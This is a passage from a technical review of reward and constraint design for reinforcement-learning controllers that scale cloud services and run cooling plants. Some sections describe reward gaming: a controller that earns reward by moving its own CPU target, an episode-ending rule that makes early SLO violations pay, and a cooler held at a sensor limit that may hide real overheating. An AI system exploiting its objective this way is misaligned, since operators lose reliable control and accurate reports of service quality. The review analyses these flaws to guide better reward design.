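The divisor can also be a business figure that changes for unrelated reasons. The autoscaler by Su and colleagues gives a weight of 0.7 to latency improvements, as a fraction of a baseline latency, and 0.3 to cost increases, as a fraction of a budget. Suppose the baseline is 200 ms and the budget is $10 an hour. Considering only these two terms, spending an extra dollar an hour lowers the reward by 0.03 and each millisecond saved raises it by 0.0035, so the extra dollar must cut latency by nearly 9 ms to be worthwhile. If the company doubles the budget, that threshold falls to about 4 ms. The company might want this, since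 a larger budget could mean that money matters less. But if it raised the budget because it expects more traffic, it has accidentally let the controller spend more to save each millisecond.

Rescaling only some of the terms has a similar result. The power controller in *K8S Power Irrigation* penalises high frequencies in two parts of a processor, the cores and the "uncore" circuits they share. Its designers compared three pairs of weights for these penalties: 0.1 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and 1 and 2. The second weight is always twice the first, but the smaller pairs flattened the reward once the service met its target, which weakened the incentive to save power. The designers chose 1 and 2. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues rescale their entire reward to run from −1 to 0, which leaves the trade-off between replicas and violations unchanged.

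A bonus for success is also a hidden weight. The proof in *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* implies that the bonus distorts the ratios between penalties, and that subtracting it from each penalty restores them.

### How a small weight hides 1,500 reconfigurations

Stability is usually the goal with the smallest weight. *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019) presents a widely cited autoscaler that changes both the number of containers (packages in which software runs, here one per replica) and each one's share of a processor. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) re-ran it and examined the separate terms in its total cost. The published weights are 0.90 for meeting the SLA, 0.09 for resources and 0.01 for reconfigurations.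 If each term runs from 0 to 1, the controller should reconfigure up to 90 times to avoid one violation.

Under normal conditions, the learned controller reconfigured the system roughly 1,500 times per evaluation window, about 27 times as often as the simple threshold rule that comes with the simulator, which did so 56 times. Each change adds 0.01 to a controller's cost, so the extra 1,440 or so changes add only about 14 units. The total cost alone does not show how much more often the learned controller changed the system.

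The threshold rule already led by 99 units at the published weights. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight on churn to 0.30, its lead grew to 487. (Their results table puts the original lead at 85.8 units, so the increase is between fivefold and sixfold.) They tried a range of churn weights, and in each test condition the same controller came out ahead at every weight. The weight changed only the size of the lead, so this is a weaker example of misleading weights than the jump from 99 to 487 suggests. An operator still can't learn about the 1,500 changes from the total.

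Whether 1,500 changes matter depends on what each one does. In a talk, *Autonomic Container Elasticity through Reinforcement Learning*, Rossi (2018) presented an earlier version of the autoscaler that penalized reconfigurations because changing a container's processor share makes the application temporarily unavailable. Yet the weight was 0.001, against 0.98 for performance, so 980 changes counted as much as one violation. The learned controllers in that version had reconfiguration rates between 34% and 93%. Restarting a web replica that keeps no data may cause almost no disruption, but restarting a database that has to reload its cache causes more. Engineers looking for the cause of an outage would also much rather search through 56 recent changes than 1,500.

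Khilji and colleagues recommend reporting violations, churn, overload peaks and tail latency separately, so that readers can apply weights that suit their own systems. This helps people judge a finished controller but not train one, because the training algorithm still needs the measures combined into one number.

Measuring how much a change disrupts the service can give a better churn weight. da Silva Veith, de Souza and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Reconfiguring Data Stream Analytics on Edge Computing*, do this for applications that process sensor data as it arrives. Their controller moves processing steps between cloud servers and small devices near the sensors. The churn term is the downtime that a set of moves causes, based on the time needed to transfer each step's code and stored data. The moves happen in parallel, so only the longest one counts,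 and relocating five small steps can cause less downtime than relocating one large one. They normalise this downtime and add it, with weights, to latency, network traffic and money. The other terms were needed because methods that minimised latency alone could substantially increase traffic and communication costs.

### Weights as prices

Much of the confusion over units disappears if every term is in money. Ding and Wang (2026), in *HELIOS*, describe a system that runs 200 services across the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A language model writes small control programs, a simulator scores them, and the best one takes over the job. The system thus searches over programs where reinforcement learning would train a policy, but it needs a single score just the same:

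$$J = \text{cloud bill} + \$0.50 \times V_{\text{standard}} + \$5 \times V_{\text{premium}}$$

Here $V$ counts violated service-steps. A service-step is one service over five minutes, and it is violated if the service is down or its machine is overloaded. An hour of violations therefore costs $60 for a premium service and $6 for a standard one. A manager who has never seen a reward function can compare these figures with the credits in customer contracts and object if they look wrong. The $5 charged for one premium service-step would pay for about 118 processor-hours at Amazon's ordinary rate.

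Churn needs no separate weight here because moving a service to another provider already costs money. Each move takes the service down for two steps, which costs $10 for a premium service, and transferring data costs about nine cents or more per gigabyte. The system also caps the number of moves per step. In the main tests, the winning program never moved a service.

Ding and Wang call their prices "stylized" and acknowledge that they haven't verified how other weightings would affect the results. But they publish the components of the score, so much of that effect can be calculated. The table uses their three-day test and compares the HELIOS program with a greedy rule and a planner. The greedy rule picks the cheapest capacity after allowing for the risk of interruption. The planner solves an optimisation problem with exact knowledge of how much capacity each service reserves. The violation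 counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the price of a standard violation stays at $0.50.

| Controller | Cloud bill | Premium violations | Standard violations | Total at $1 per premium violation | Total at $5 | Total at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | $665 | 118.2 | 326 | **$946** | $1,419 | $5,556 |
| HELIOS program | $723 | 83.5 | 288 | $951 | **$1,284** | $4,207 |
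| Planner | $1,207 | 69.0 | 304 | $1,428 | $1,704 | **$4,119** |

The HELIOS program is the best of the three when a premium violation costs between about $1.10 and $34. The greedy rule is best below that range, and the planner is best above it. These limits are rough because the planner's bill varied by about $200 between runs. Still, the range is wide, so an operator who is unsure whether the right price is $3 or $10 can choose between these controllers without deciding.

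The calculation only re-scores finished controllers. If the search had used a price of $40 from the start, the language model might have written a more cautious program that beat the planner. The same caveat applies to *Learning to Remember*, which changed each weight by 50% in both directions and recomputed every controller's mean reward on the existing evaluation runs. This tests whether the scores of existing controllers depend on the exact weights, but not how a controller trained on other weights would behave.

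### A policy that no weights will choose

None of the three controllers in the table beats another on both the cloud bill and premium violations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on one, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front. Each controller in the table is best at some price, so adjusting the price is enough to reach any of them, but this isn't true of every Pareto front.

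Suppose an operator can choose between three policies with the following daily cost and number of violations.

| Policy | Cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 1 | 10 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 |
| Cautious | 10 | 1 |

All three are Pareto-optimal. Let $w$ be the weight on cost and $1-w$ the weight on violations, with the lowest total winning. The totals are:

$$\text{Thrifty: } 10 - 9w \qquad \text{Middle: } 6 \qquad \text{Cautious: } 1 + 9w$$

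The middle policy beats the thrifty one only if $w < 4/9$ and the cautious one only if $w > 5/9$, so no value of $w$ lets it beat both. The thrifty and cautious totals always average 5.5, so at least one of them is always below the middle policy's total of 6.

An operator who wants the middle policy might try fine-tuning the weights, but the behaviour would jump straight from the cautious policy to the thrifty one. The cautious policy scores best at $w = 0.49$, with a cost of 10 and one violation, and the thrifty policy scores best at $w = 0.51$, with a cost of 1 and ten violations.

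The weighted sum has a good defence here. If the controller runs the thrifty policy on half the days and the cautious policy on the other half, it averages a cost of 5.5 and 5.5 violations, which is better than the middle policy on both counts. More generally, whenever a weighted sum can't select a policy, some mixture of policies that it can select does at least as well on long-run averages.

The defence fails if the operator cares about individual days. If a contract allows seven violations a day, the middle policy always complies, but the mixture breaks the contract every other day by causing ten. A better day afterwards does little for the customers affected. A system that alternates between two very different policies is also harder for engineers to understand.

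Other ways of combining goals can choose the middle policy. The Tchebycheff method scores each policy by its largest weighted penalty instead of the sum. With equal weights of 0.5, the thrifty and cautious policies both score 5 and the middle policy scores 3, so the middle one wins. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, study a smoothed version of this rule. For decision processes small enough to write out as a table, and under mild conditions, they prove that each setting of the preferences leads to exactly one best combination of returns, and that a small change in the preferences changes those returns by a correspondingly small amount. This rules out the jump between 0.49 and 0.51. But the result concerns average returns, so it doesn't protect against the bad Tuesday.

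### Choosing the weights after training

With a fixed weighted sum, the operator has to choose exchange rates between goals before seeing what they lead to. Multi-objective reinforcement learning can postpone that choice by training a set of policies spread along the Pareto front and letting the operator pick one. The operator then compares outcomes, such as a $665 bill with 118 premium violations and a $723 bill with 84, which is easier than comparing weights of 0.7 and 0.8. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for dividing resources among competing demands, notes that these methods have to produce a population of solutions and that an operator who already has a particular preference can't simply enter it and get the matching policy.

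As an alternative, the benchmark tests a single policy that takes the preference as an input. This preference-conditioned policy has the form $\pi(a \mid s, w)$ instead of $\pi(a \mid s)$, where $w$ is the list of weights. The algorithm trains with many different weights, and afterwards the operator can set any weights within the range used in training. An online shop could raise the weight on violations in December and lower it in January without retraining. The learning problem is harder because one network has to learn many behaviours, and the result only approximates the best policy for each setting.

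Pinterest uses a related idea in its recommendation system, which, like a server controller, has to balance conflicting goals. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a system that learns a separate estimate of future value for each objective and combines the estimates only when it makes a choice, using a parameter $\alpha$. Before changing $\alpha$, staff use logged data to estimate how each setting would affect each objective compared with the current system. They can then change the trade-off, and quickly change it back, by editing a configuration value.

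Estimates of future violations depend on the server controller's later actions, which change with the weights. If the system learned its estimates while running a cautious policy, they will be too low for a thrifty one. The further the operator moves $\alpha$ from the settings used in training, the less reliable the estimates become.

### Weights that adjust themselves

Some recent systems change the weights automatically. Mostafa, Mohan and Wang (2025), in *SLA-MORL*, present a controller that assigns processors to machine-learning training jobs. The user asks for priority on time, on cost or on a balance of the two, and can set a deadline or budget. With priority on time, the initial weights are 0.6 for time, 0.1 for cost and 0.3 for efficient use of the hardware. When the job violates one of its targets, the system raises the corresponding weight:

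$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i + 0.5\, v_i}{\sum_j \left(w_j + 0.5\, v_j\right)}$$

where $v_i$ is the severity of the violation, from 0 to 1, and is zero for targets that the job is meeting. Suppose a time-priority job has overrun its budget so badly that $v_{\text{cost}} = 1$ and is otherwise on track. The weight on cost rises from 0.1 to 0.6 before rescaling, and the final weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The user asked for time to count six times as much as cost, and it now counts the same.

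That is sensible if the budget is a firm limit and the deadline is flexible. If the job has to finish before a product launch and the budget was a guess, it could be a serious mistake, because saving money may delay the job. The rule gives more weight to a goal when its target is violated, even though the user may only have set an unrealistic target.

The changing weights, however, amount to one fixed, more complicated reward function, because the state that the controller observes includes both violation severity and the user's chosen priority. The user's priorities therefore haven't really passed to the machine. The function's authors wrote the 0.5 and the update rule, and in effect decided for every user how quickly an overrun should override a stated priority.

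Mostafa and colleagues tested the system on 13 training workloads on a real computing cluster. Replacing the adaptive weights with fixed ones reduced SLA compliance by 31% on average, and by 42% for time-priority jobs. The evidence is shaky because one results table gives an average cost reduction of 49.8% for cost-priority jobs and another gives 68.8% overall, apparently for the same 13 workloads. The results section also contains a stray line of text from a chatbot's interface, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the numbers.

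Filippini (2026), in *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization*, goes further and has a second learning program choose the weights. The system, MAMO, controls the number of replicas of a small function running near its users. The first program learns to choose replicas under the cost

$$C = (1-w) \times \frac{\text{replicas}}{10} + w \times p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the system rejects a request and a replica has a unit price of 1. The second program picks $w$, lets the first one train for 15,000 iterations, and then checks the results. If average rejections exceed 5%, the second program gets a reward of zero. Otherwise it gets a positive reward that is meant to favour cheaper settings. (The paper sets this reward equal to the cost, which taken literally would favour expensive settings, so the actual implementation presumably differs.)

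Starting from $w = 0.99$, the second program settled on values between 0.8 and 0.9, with average rejections close to 5%. It used slightly more replicas than the minimum that an exact solver had found with perfect knowledge of the traffic. At a weight of 0.8, a replica has to cut rejections by at least 2.5 percentage points to be worth adding, and at 0.9, by at least 1.1 points. This range would have been hard to guess in advance. But the test covered only one function under a smooth, artificial daily cycle with 10% noise. Filippini leaves comparisons with other ways of finding the weight to future work, and with only one weight to find, trying ten values might have worked as well.

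In MAMO a person still sets the goal, which is to keep rejections below 5% as cheaply as possible, but the system adjusts the weight to meet it. For many operators this is an improvement, because a tolerable rejection rate is easier to state than the price they would pay to avoid each rejection. However, an operator who chooses 5% doesn't know what it will cost, because the system keeps quality the same when conditions get worse and lets the price of avoiding each rejection rise as far as it has to. A fixed weight would cap that price and let quality drop instead.

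One reward term in *Learning to Remember* gives the controller more say in its own goal than either of these systems does. The controller sets the CPU target for a Kubernetes autoscaler, and the term for efficient CPU use, which has a weight of 0.25, is highest when actual use matches that target. The designers did this to make the reward consistent with how the system operates, but it means that no person has specified how busy the processors should be. The controller can earn this part of its reward by making the processors busier or by moving the target closer to their current use, and only the other terms give it a reason to prefer one over the other.

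## When should a goal be a limit instead of a term in the reward?

In a weighted sum, a large enough saving on servers always justifies one more SLO violation. Khilji and colleagues, who re-ran the autoscaler that gave reconfigurations a weight of 0.01, object to this because they see an SLO as a condition the system has to meet. They call it a "category error" to make it a reward term that the controller can trade against others. If they are right, neither better weights nor better measurements will solve the problem. They propose deriving the objective from the operator's contracts and writing the SLO as a constraint, a limit the controller must respect while it optimises something else. Their experiments don't test this proposal, because none of the controllers they compared works under a constraint.

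### What service targets already allow

Real service targets count against the argument in two ways. First, an SLO already permits failures. The online shop can answer 100,000 requests late each month and still meet its 99% objective, so one slow page does not violate it. Second, an SLA often sets a price for failure. If a provider owes a customer $5 for every bad five minutes and loses nothing else, a controller that counts each one as a $5 cost will earn the provider more than a controller that avoids them at any expense.

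Neither feature fully justifies the usual weighted reward. Under the 99% objective, the shop can have 100,000 slow requests without penalty, and the next one breaks the objective, whereas a weight penalizes each slow request equally. A weight also can't be compared directly with the objective. One of Rossi's controllers had a pair of equal weights and spent 39% of its time in violation, which nobody could have predicted from the weights alone. And a contract's payment may account for only a small part of the damage, since a customer who leaves costs the provider much more than $5.

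The choice therefore depends on what the operator knows. An operator who knows the full harm a failure causes should include a matching penalty in the reward. Many operators know only how many failures they can tolerate, and for them a limit is more natural, because training can then work out the penalty. Some events, such as deleting the last copy of a database, mustn't happen even once. Neither a finite penalty nor a tolerable rate makes sense for those, so engineers have to prevent the controller from causing them some way other than through the reward.

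### Constrained decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary kind, with a limit on each. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the standard form:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_{k,t}\right] \le q_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$

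Here $c_{k,t}$ is the amount of cost $k$ at step $t$, and $q_k$ is the most the operator will accept. In the replica benchmark, the reward would keep only the replica penalty, −0.01 per replica, and $c_t$ would be 1 for a step that violates the SLO and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount weights over an endless run add up to 100, so limiting violations to 1% of steps corresponds to $q = 1$.

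The most common way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty but lets the size of the penalty vary. With a single limit, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(r_t - \lambda c_t\right)\right] + \lambda q$$

For any fixed value of the multiplier $\lambda$, the controller faces an ordinary reward, $r_t - \lambda c_t$, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on it. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the violations with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

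$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured} - \text{allowed})\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier reacts. Too many violations raise $\lambda$, and the next round of training penalizes them more. If the controller stays well under the limit, $\lambda$ falls, which lets the controller save money. The multiplier can't go below zero, because a negative penalty would reward violations.

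A multiplier and a hand-picked weight appear in the same place in the reward. An operator who picks a weight sets the penalty for each violation and finds out the violation rate afterwards. With a limit, such as MAMO's 5% on rejections, the operator sets the rate instead, and the multiplier's final value shows the penalty needed to meet it. Economists call this value a shadow price, and it measures how much the best achievable return would improve if the operator relaxed the limit slightly. If each avoided violation turns out to cost $400 in servers, the operator may decide that the limit was too strict.

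### A worked example

Suppose an autoscaler can choose between two policies, and the limit on SLO violations is 1% of steps. Policy A costs 2 per step and violates the SLO on 5% of steps. Policy B costs 4 per step and never violates it.

Policy A alone breaks the limit, and policy B alone wastes the permitted 1%. If the controller uses A for a share $x$ of the time, the violation rate is $0.05x$, which reaches 1% at $x = 0.2$. The best solution is therefore to use A a fifth of the time and B the rest, at a cost of

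$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 4 = 3.6$$

Switching from A to B adds 2 to the cost and removes 0.05 violations per step, so avoiding one violation adds 2/0.05 = 40 to the cost. As a check, raising the limit by one percentage point, to 2%, would allow A for two-fifths of the time and lower the cost by 0.4, to 3.2, which is again 40 per violation.

An operator can't get this result by choosing a weight. If the penalty for a violation is below 40, policy A always scores better, and the service violates its SLO 5% of the time. Above 40, policy B always scores better, and the operator pays the full 4. At exactly 40, both policies and every mixture of them score the same.

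Training deals with this by moving the multiplier back and forth across 40. With $\eta = 10$, a round that ends in policy A raises $\lambda$ by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4, and a round that ends in policy B lowers it by 0.1. Over many rounds, B comes up four times as often as A, which is the right proportion. But an engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets only A or B. To get the mixture, the engineer has to save several policies and alternate between them, or use an algorithm whose policy can choose actions at random in the right proportions.

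Rawat explains that the best solution under $K$ limits mixes at most $K + 1$ deterministic policies. In Rawat's simulation of a factory with a carbon budget, the exact solution chooses at random between dirty and clean energy in one state. It earns 186.4 and emits 31.35, which uses the whole budget. The Lagrangian learner settled on a policy without the random choice, earned 178.4 and emitted 28.44. Its multiplier ended near 1.40, although the true shadow price was 1.20, so an operator should treat a learned multiplier as an estimate.

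### What a limit on an average still allows

The limit in a constrained decision process applies to an expected total. A 1% limit allows 7 hours and 12 minutes of violations in a 30-day month, however those hours are distributed. A controller that runs the shop perfectly for 29 days and lets it go down for seven hours on the day of a sale is within the limit. The expectation also averages over possible futures. If a controller violates the SLO on 20% of steps in one month out of twenty and never in the others, its average is 1%, but its violation rate in the bad month is twenty times the limit.

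This is also a problem for the "category error" argument. Khilji and colleagues recommend using constrained decision processes to write contracts as hard constraints. A hard constraint must normally hold every time, but a standard constrained decision process guarantees only that it holds on average. This lets the operator control the violation rate, which a weight in the reward doesn't, but the system can still violate the SLO.

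Operators can come closer by adding more specific limits, such as one for ordinary hours and another for sale hours, each with its own multiplier. Some limits apply only under certain conditions. For example, an operator might require the payment service to keep at least four replicas if the cluster runs short of memory. In *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the multiplier method to such if-then limits. These limits are met when either the condition is false or the consequence is true, so the algorithm has to choose which to work towards. They tested it on simulated medical supplies and pesticide spraying, not on computer systems.

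Another option is to limit the worst reading over a period instead of the average. This suits temperatures, because keeping a room cool for the rest of the day doesn't make ten minutes of overheating safe.

### Does a multiplier beat fixed weights?

*SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (November 2026), which also contains the proof about bonuses for success, simulates systems small enough that the best possible policy can be computed exactly. In the smallest one, a controller sends each incoming task to one of two nearby servers or to a distant cloud. Critical tasks have to finish within 50 ms and analytics tasks within 90 ms. The nearby servers have no spare capacity on average, and the cloud is too slow for either deadline, so some tasks must miss their deadlines. The operator weights a critical miss at 10 and an analytics miss at 2. Under those weights, the best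 policy misses the deadline for 2.1% of critical tasks and 15.8% of analytics tasks.

The constrained controller had a limit on critical misses instead of a fixed weight. The researchers set the limit at 2.1%, the rate of the best policy, so they knew the controller could meet it. They started the multiplier at 10. The table shows averages over ten training runs of the same learning algorithm, PPO.

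| Reward | Critical tasks missed | Cost above the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights of 10 and 2 | 2.9% | 11% |
| Fixed weights corrected for the bonus | 2.7% | 9% |
| Multiplier with a reachable limit | 2.6% | 10% |
| Rising penalties with unreachable limits | 5.6% to 7.1% | 38% to 58% |

The first three rows are too close to tell apart. The constrained controller met its limit in only one of the ten runs. It still missed 2.9% of critical tasks during the second half of training, but the multiplier had risen only from 10 to 13.7 because each update adds just a small multiple of the excess. In the largest system, with four nearby servers and three classes of task, the constrained controller ended 68% above the best cost and never met both of its limits. The fixed weights ended 76% above the best cost, or 68% with the correction.

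This result is evidence that setting a limit in training doesn't guarantee that the trained controller will stay within it. An operator whose contract allows 2% should probably train with a stricter limit and check the result. The result is weaker evidence against multipliers in general, because the researchers scored every controller by the operator's weights, so the fixed-weight controllers trained on almost the same measure that the test used. A multiplier is meant for an operator who doesn't have those weights. However, the constrained controller benefited from a limit taken from the exact solution, which such an operator wouldn't have.

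The last row of the table is a warning about limits that no policy can meet. It comes from the researchers' reconstruction of a published scheduler that raises a class's penalty whenever more than 5% of its recent tasks miss their deadline. In this system, every possible policy satisfies

$$0.62\,v_1 + 0.38\,v_2 \ge 0.059$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the miss rates of critical and analytics tasks. If both rates were 5%, the left side would be 0.05, so meeting both targets is impossible. Both penalties therefore rose during training. The critical penalty went from 10 to between 11 and 38, depending on the version, and the analytics penalty from 2 to between 5 and 24. Including the bonus, the operator's ratio of 5 to 1 shrank to between 1.5 and 2 to 1. The size of each increase depends only on how far a class is from its target, so the operator's original weights matter less and less as the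 penalties grow. The controller then gave up critical tasks to save analytics tasks that the operator cared about much less. (The original publication doesn't give the starting penalties or the step size, so the researchers had to choose them.)

An operator can guard against this by putting a ceiling on each multiplier. When a limit cannot be met, its multiplier rises to the ceiling and then acts as a fixed weight, so the ceilings should be in the ratio that the operator would want in an emergency. But to choose them, the operator has to decide how to trade one goal against another, which the limits were supposed to make unnecessary.

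A single multiplier may also fail when one controller has many different jobs. Rawat describes a DeepMind system that has handled part of YouTube's live traffic. It decides how strongly to compress each frame of a video, aiming for the best picture within a limit on data rate. No one multiplier suited all videos and all limits, and the developers found the Lagrangian version hard to tune. Their replacement gives the controller +1 if it beats the running average of its own past results on the same video and limit, and −1 if it doesn't. The comparison ranks results first by how far the video overshoots its limit and only then by picture quality, so no gain in quality can compensate for a worse overshoot. In tests, the standard encoder exceeded its limit on 64% of videos, and the learned controller still did on 20%.

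### Limits outside the reward

A Lagrangian learner learns to stay within a limit by first exceeding it, because the multiplier rises only after violations. This does no harm in a simulator. But Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* that a controller still trying out actions in a live plant has to avoid overheating a critical facility. Engineers therefore enforce many limits in ways that don't depend on what the controller has learned.

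The simplest way to enforce a limit is to remove forbidden actions from the list before the controller chooses, which researchers call action masking. Khilji and colleagues note that much of the necessary knowledge exists before training, because the interface to a cluster already defines which actions are possible. A controller can't remove a replica when none is running, or place one on a machine without room for it. An operator can add similar rules, such as never running fewer than two replicas of the payment service. A mask works perfectly for a limit on the action itself but less well for a limit on its consequences, because someone has to predict them. A rule such as "never choose an action that leads to slow pages" is only as reliable as the forecast of response times.

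A second program can also check each action the controller chooses, and reject or change it. This protects the system against bugs in the learned controller as well as bad decisions. But it can disrupt training if the learner isn't told about the change, because the learner will credit the result to the action it chose instead of the one that ran.

Designers sometimes end the training episode when the controller breaks a limit. This discourages violations if every step of good service earns a positive reward, because the controller loses all the rewards still to come. But if every step has a negative reward, ending the episode lets the controller avoid the remaining penalties, which gives it an incentive to break the limit as soon as possible.

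The replica benchmark's reward is always negative, so ending the episode at the first violation would cause this problem. Suppose the service needs four replicas to meet the SLO. A controller that keeps four running gets −0.04 per step, which with $\gamma = 0.99$ adds up to −4 over an endless run. A controller that immediately drops to two gets −1.02 once and nothing afterwards. The second return is higher, so training would favour the controller that violates the SLO.

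Adding 1 to every reward reverses the result. Good service now earns 0.96 per step, or 96 in total, and the immediate violation earns −0.02. In a run that never ends, adding a constant gives every policy the same extra return, so their ranking stays the same. The constant matters here only because the controller can decide how long the run lasts. A designer who wants to keep negative rewards can add a final penalty at least as large as the total loss from the worst service that could have followed. In the benchmark, the worst possible step scores −1.10, so a final penalty of 110 is enough. A final penalty also fits the operator's situation better, because a real shop still has servers to pay for and customers to answer after an outage.

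### Cooling at Google

Limits suit data-centre cooling better than they suit most other tasks in this field. The aim is to use little energy, and the failures to avoid, such as water getting too warm or a pump running outside its range, can be defined by known bounds on physical quantities. In a typical plant, chillers, which work like large refrigerators, cool water that carries heat out of the building, and towers release the heat outdoors.

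In 2016 Google introduced a system that recommended cooling settings for its staff to apply by hand. The company reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the claim because it hadn't been peer-reviewed and nobody could reproduce it. Operators told the developers that applying the recommendations took too much effort, and by 2018 Google had given a new version direct control of the cooling.

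*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a controller that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and uses neural networks to predict how possible combinations of actions would affect future energy use. It discards actions it isn't confident about and selects those that minimise energy use within a set of safety constraints. The controller, which runs in the cloud, checks its choice against a list of limits that the operators wrote. The data centre's local control system then checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. If the system still breaks a safety constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the rules they used before at any time.

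Google reported that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. These figures compare the system with the plant's past performance, not with another controller running under the same conditions. The developers also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than the plant could use. They acknowledged that this gave up some energy savings for safety, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They therefore traded off energy against risk by choosing where to set the limits rather than by choosing a weight in the reward.

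Sources disagree about whether this was reinforcement learning. Rawat declines to count it until a public first-hand source establishes that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control, which uses a model to forecast the effects of actions and picks the best plan. Google has certainly used predictive control for cooling. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a Google-scale predictive controller that learns a simple model of fans, water flow and temperature through cautious experiments, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* attributes a well-documented 17.9% cut in cost to predictive control at Google's data centres. But DeepMind researchers call the company's work reinforcement learning. Chervonyi and colleagues cite the 40% saving as an example of it, and a later DeepMind team describes its own reinforcement-learning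 algorithm as similar to the one in the 2018 system. The methods are close enough that the label may depend on the definition. In both, the controller minimises energy or cost, and the operator's safety requirements are limits rather than terms in that objective.

### Live trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a maker of building controls. One site was a chiller plant serving several university buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the controller could change 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps.

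The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes. Everything else the managers cared about went into 83 constraints. Of these, 59 limited the actions, such as a maximum temperature setting for a chiller, and the controller could always satisfy them by proposing only actions within the limits. The other 24 limited future sensor readings, such as a water supply temperature of at most 45°F. Those readings depended on the weather and the people in the building as well as on the controller.

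The team considered two standard treatments for the second group and rejected both. Penalties would have needed weights, and they found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" even though the managers would accept a small number of violations. A guarantee was impossible, because nobody can be certain about a future reading. They decided to filter actions by prediction instead. At each step the controller generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each one over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value of each constrained reading. The controller keeps an action only if

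$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

for every upper limit $u$, where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their spread, and $\alpha$ was set to 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6. If the spread is 0.3, the total is 44.9 and the action stays. If the spread is 0.6, the total is 45.2 and the controller discards it. Among the remaining actions it usually takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar adjustment for uncertainty. In 5% of steps it tries another promising action to gather data.

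To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. They left out the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as Trane's controller did. This is better evidence than a comparison with past performance, and the comparison was fair because Trane had tuned its rules before the trial. But the trials covered only two buildings in mild seasons. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment runs near full capacity and a controller has few choices.

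The filter could not handle one requirement. To limit wear, a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore used hand-written rules instead of the learned controller to set the number of running chillers. This made the restriction on switching a fixed limit, whereas the autoscalers in the previous section treated churn as a small penalty that other terms in the total could outweigh. It also took one of the most important decisions away from the learner.

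A controller that minimises energy within a limit also tends to operate right at that limit, so small measurement errors matter. At one point the controller was keeping the water supply as warm as it could, close to the 45°F maximum on the main supply sensor. The sensor inside the chiller read 2°F higher, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave a reading of exactly 45°F on the main sensor. Luo and colleagues present this as a successful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which it is if the main sensor is accurate. But if the main sensor reads 2°F low, the water is too warm and the violation goes undetected.

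Writing the constraints took a lot of work. Managers could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every unacceptable one in advance as a set of inequalities. Their first lists were too strict. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the new controller with no permitted action, so it had to hand the plant back to the old rule-based controller. The team regularly compared the two controllers' decisions and several times found that the old one had done something the new constraints prohibited. The engineers then worked out with Trane which limits the plant needed.

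There is still little evidence from newer installations. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a review from September 2026, finds that deployment has not kept up as algorithms have grown more sophisticated, and it lists sensitivity to reward design among the unresolved problems. Moving safety requirements into constraints simplifies the reward, but the controller then depends just as heavily on the limits. In the trials with Trane, people were still correcting those limits while the controller was running the plant.

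## How can a reward paid every few seconds express long-term goals such as availability?

A controller gets a reward every few seconds, but an operator judges the system over a month or a year. For some goals, the small rewards add up exactly to the long-run figure. Availability, the share of time a service is working, is harder because a controller may learn almost nothing from the rewards, even though their sum is easy to write down.

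### Spreading a job's delay over its stay

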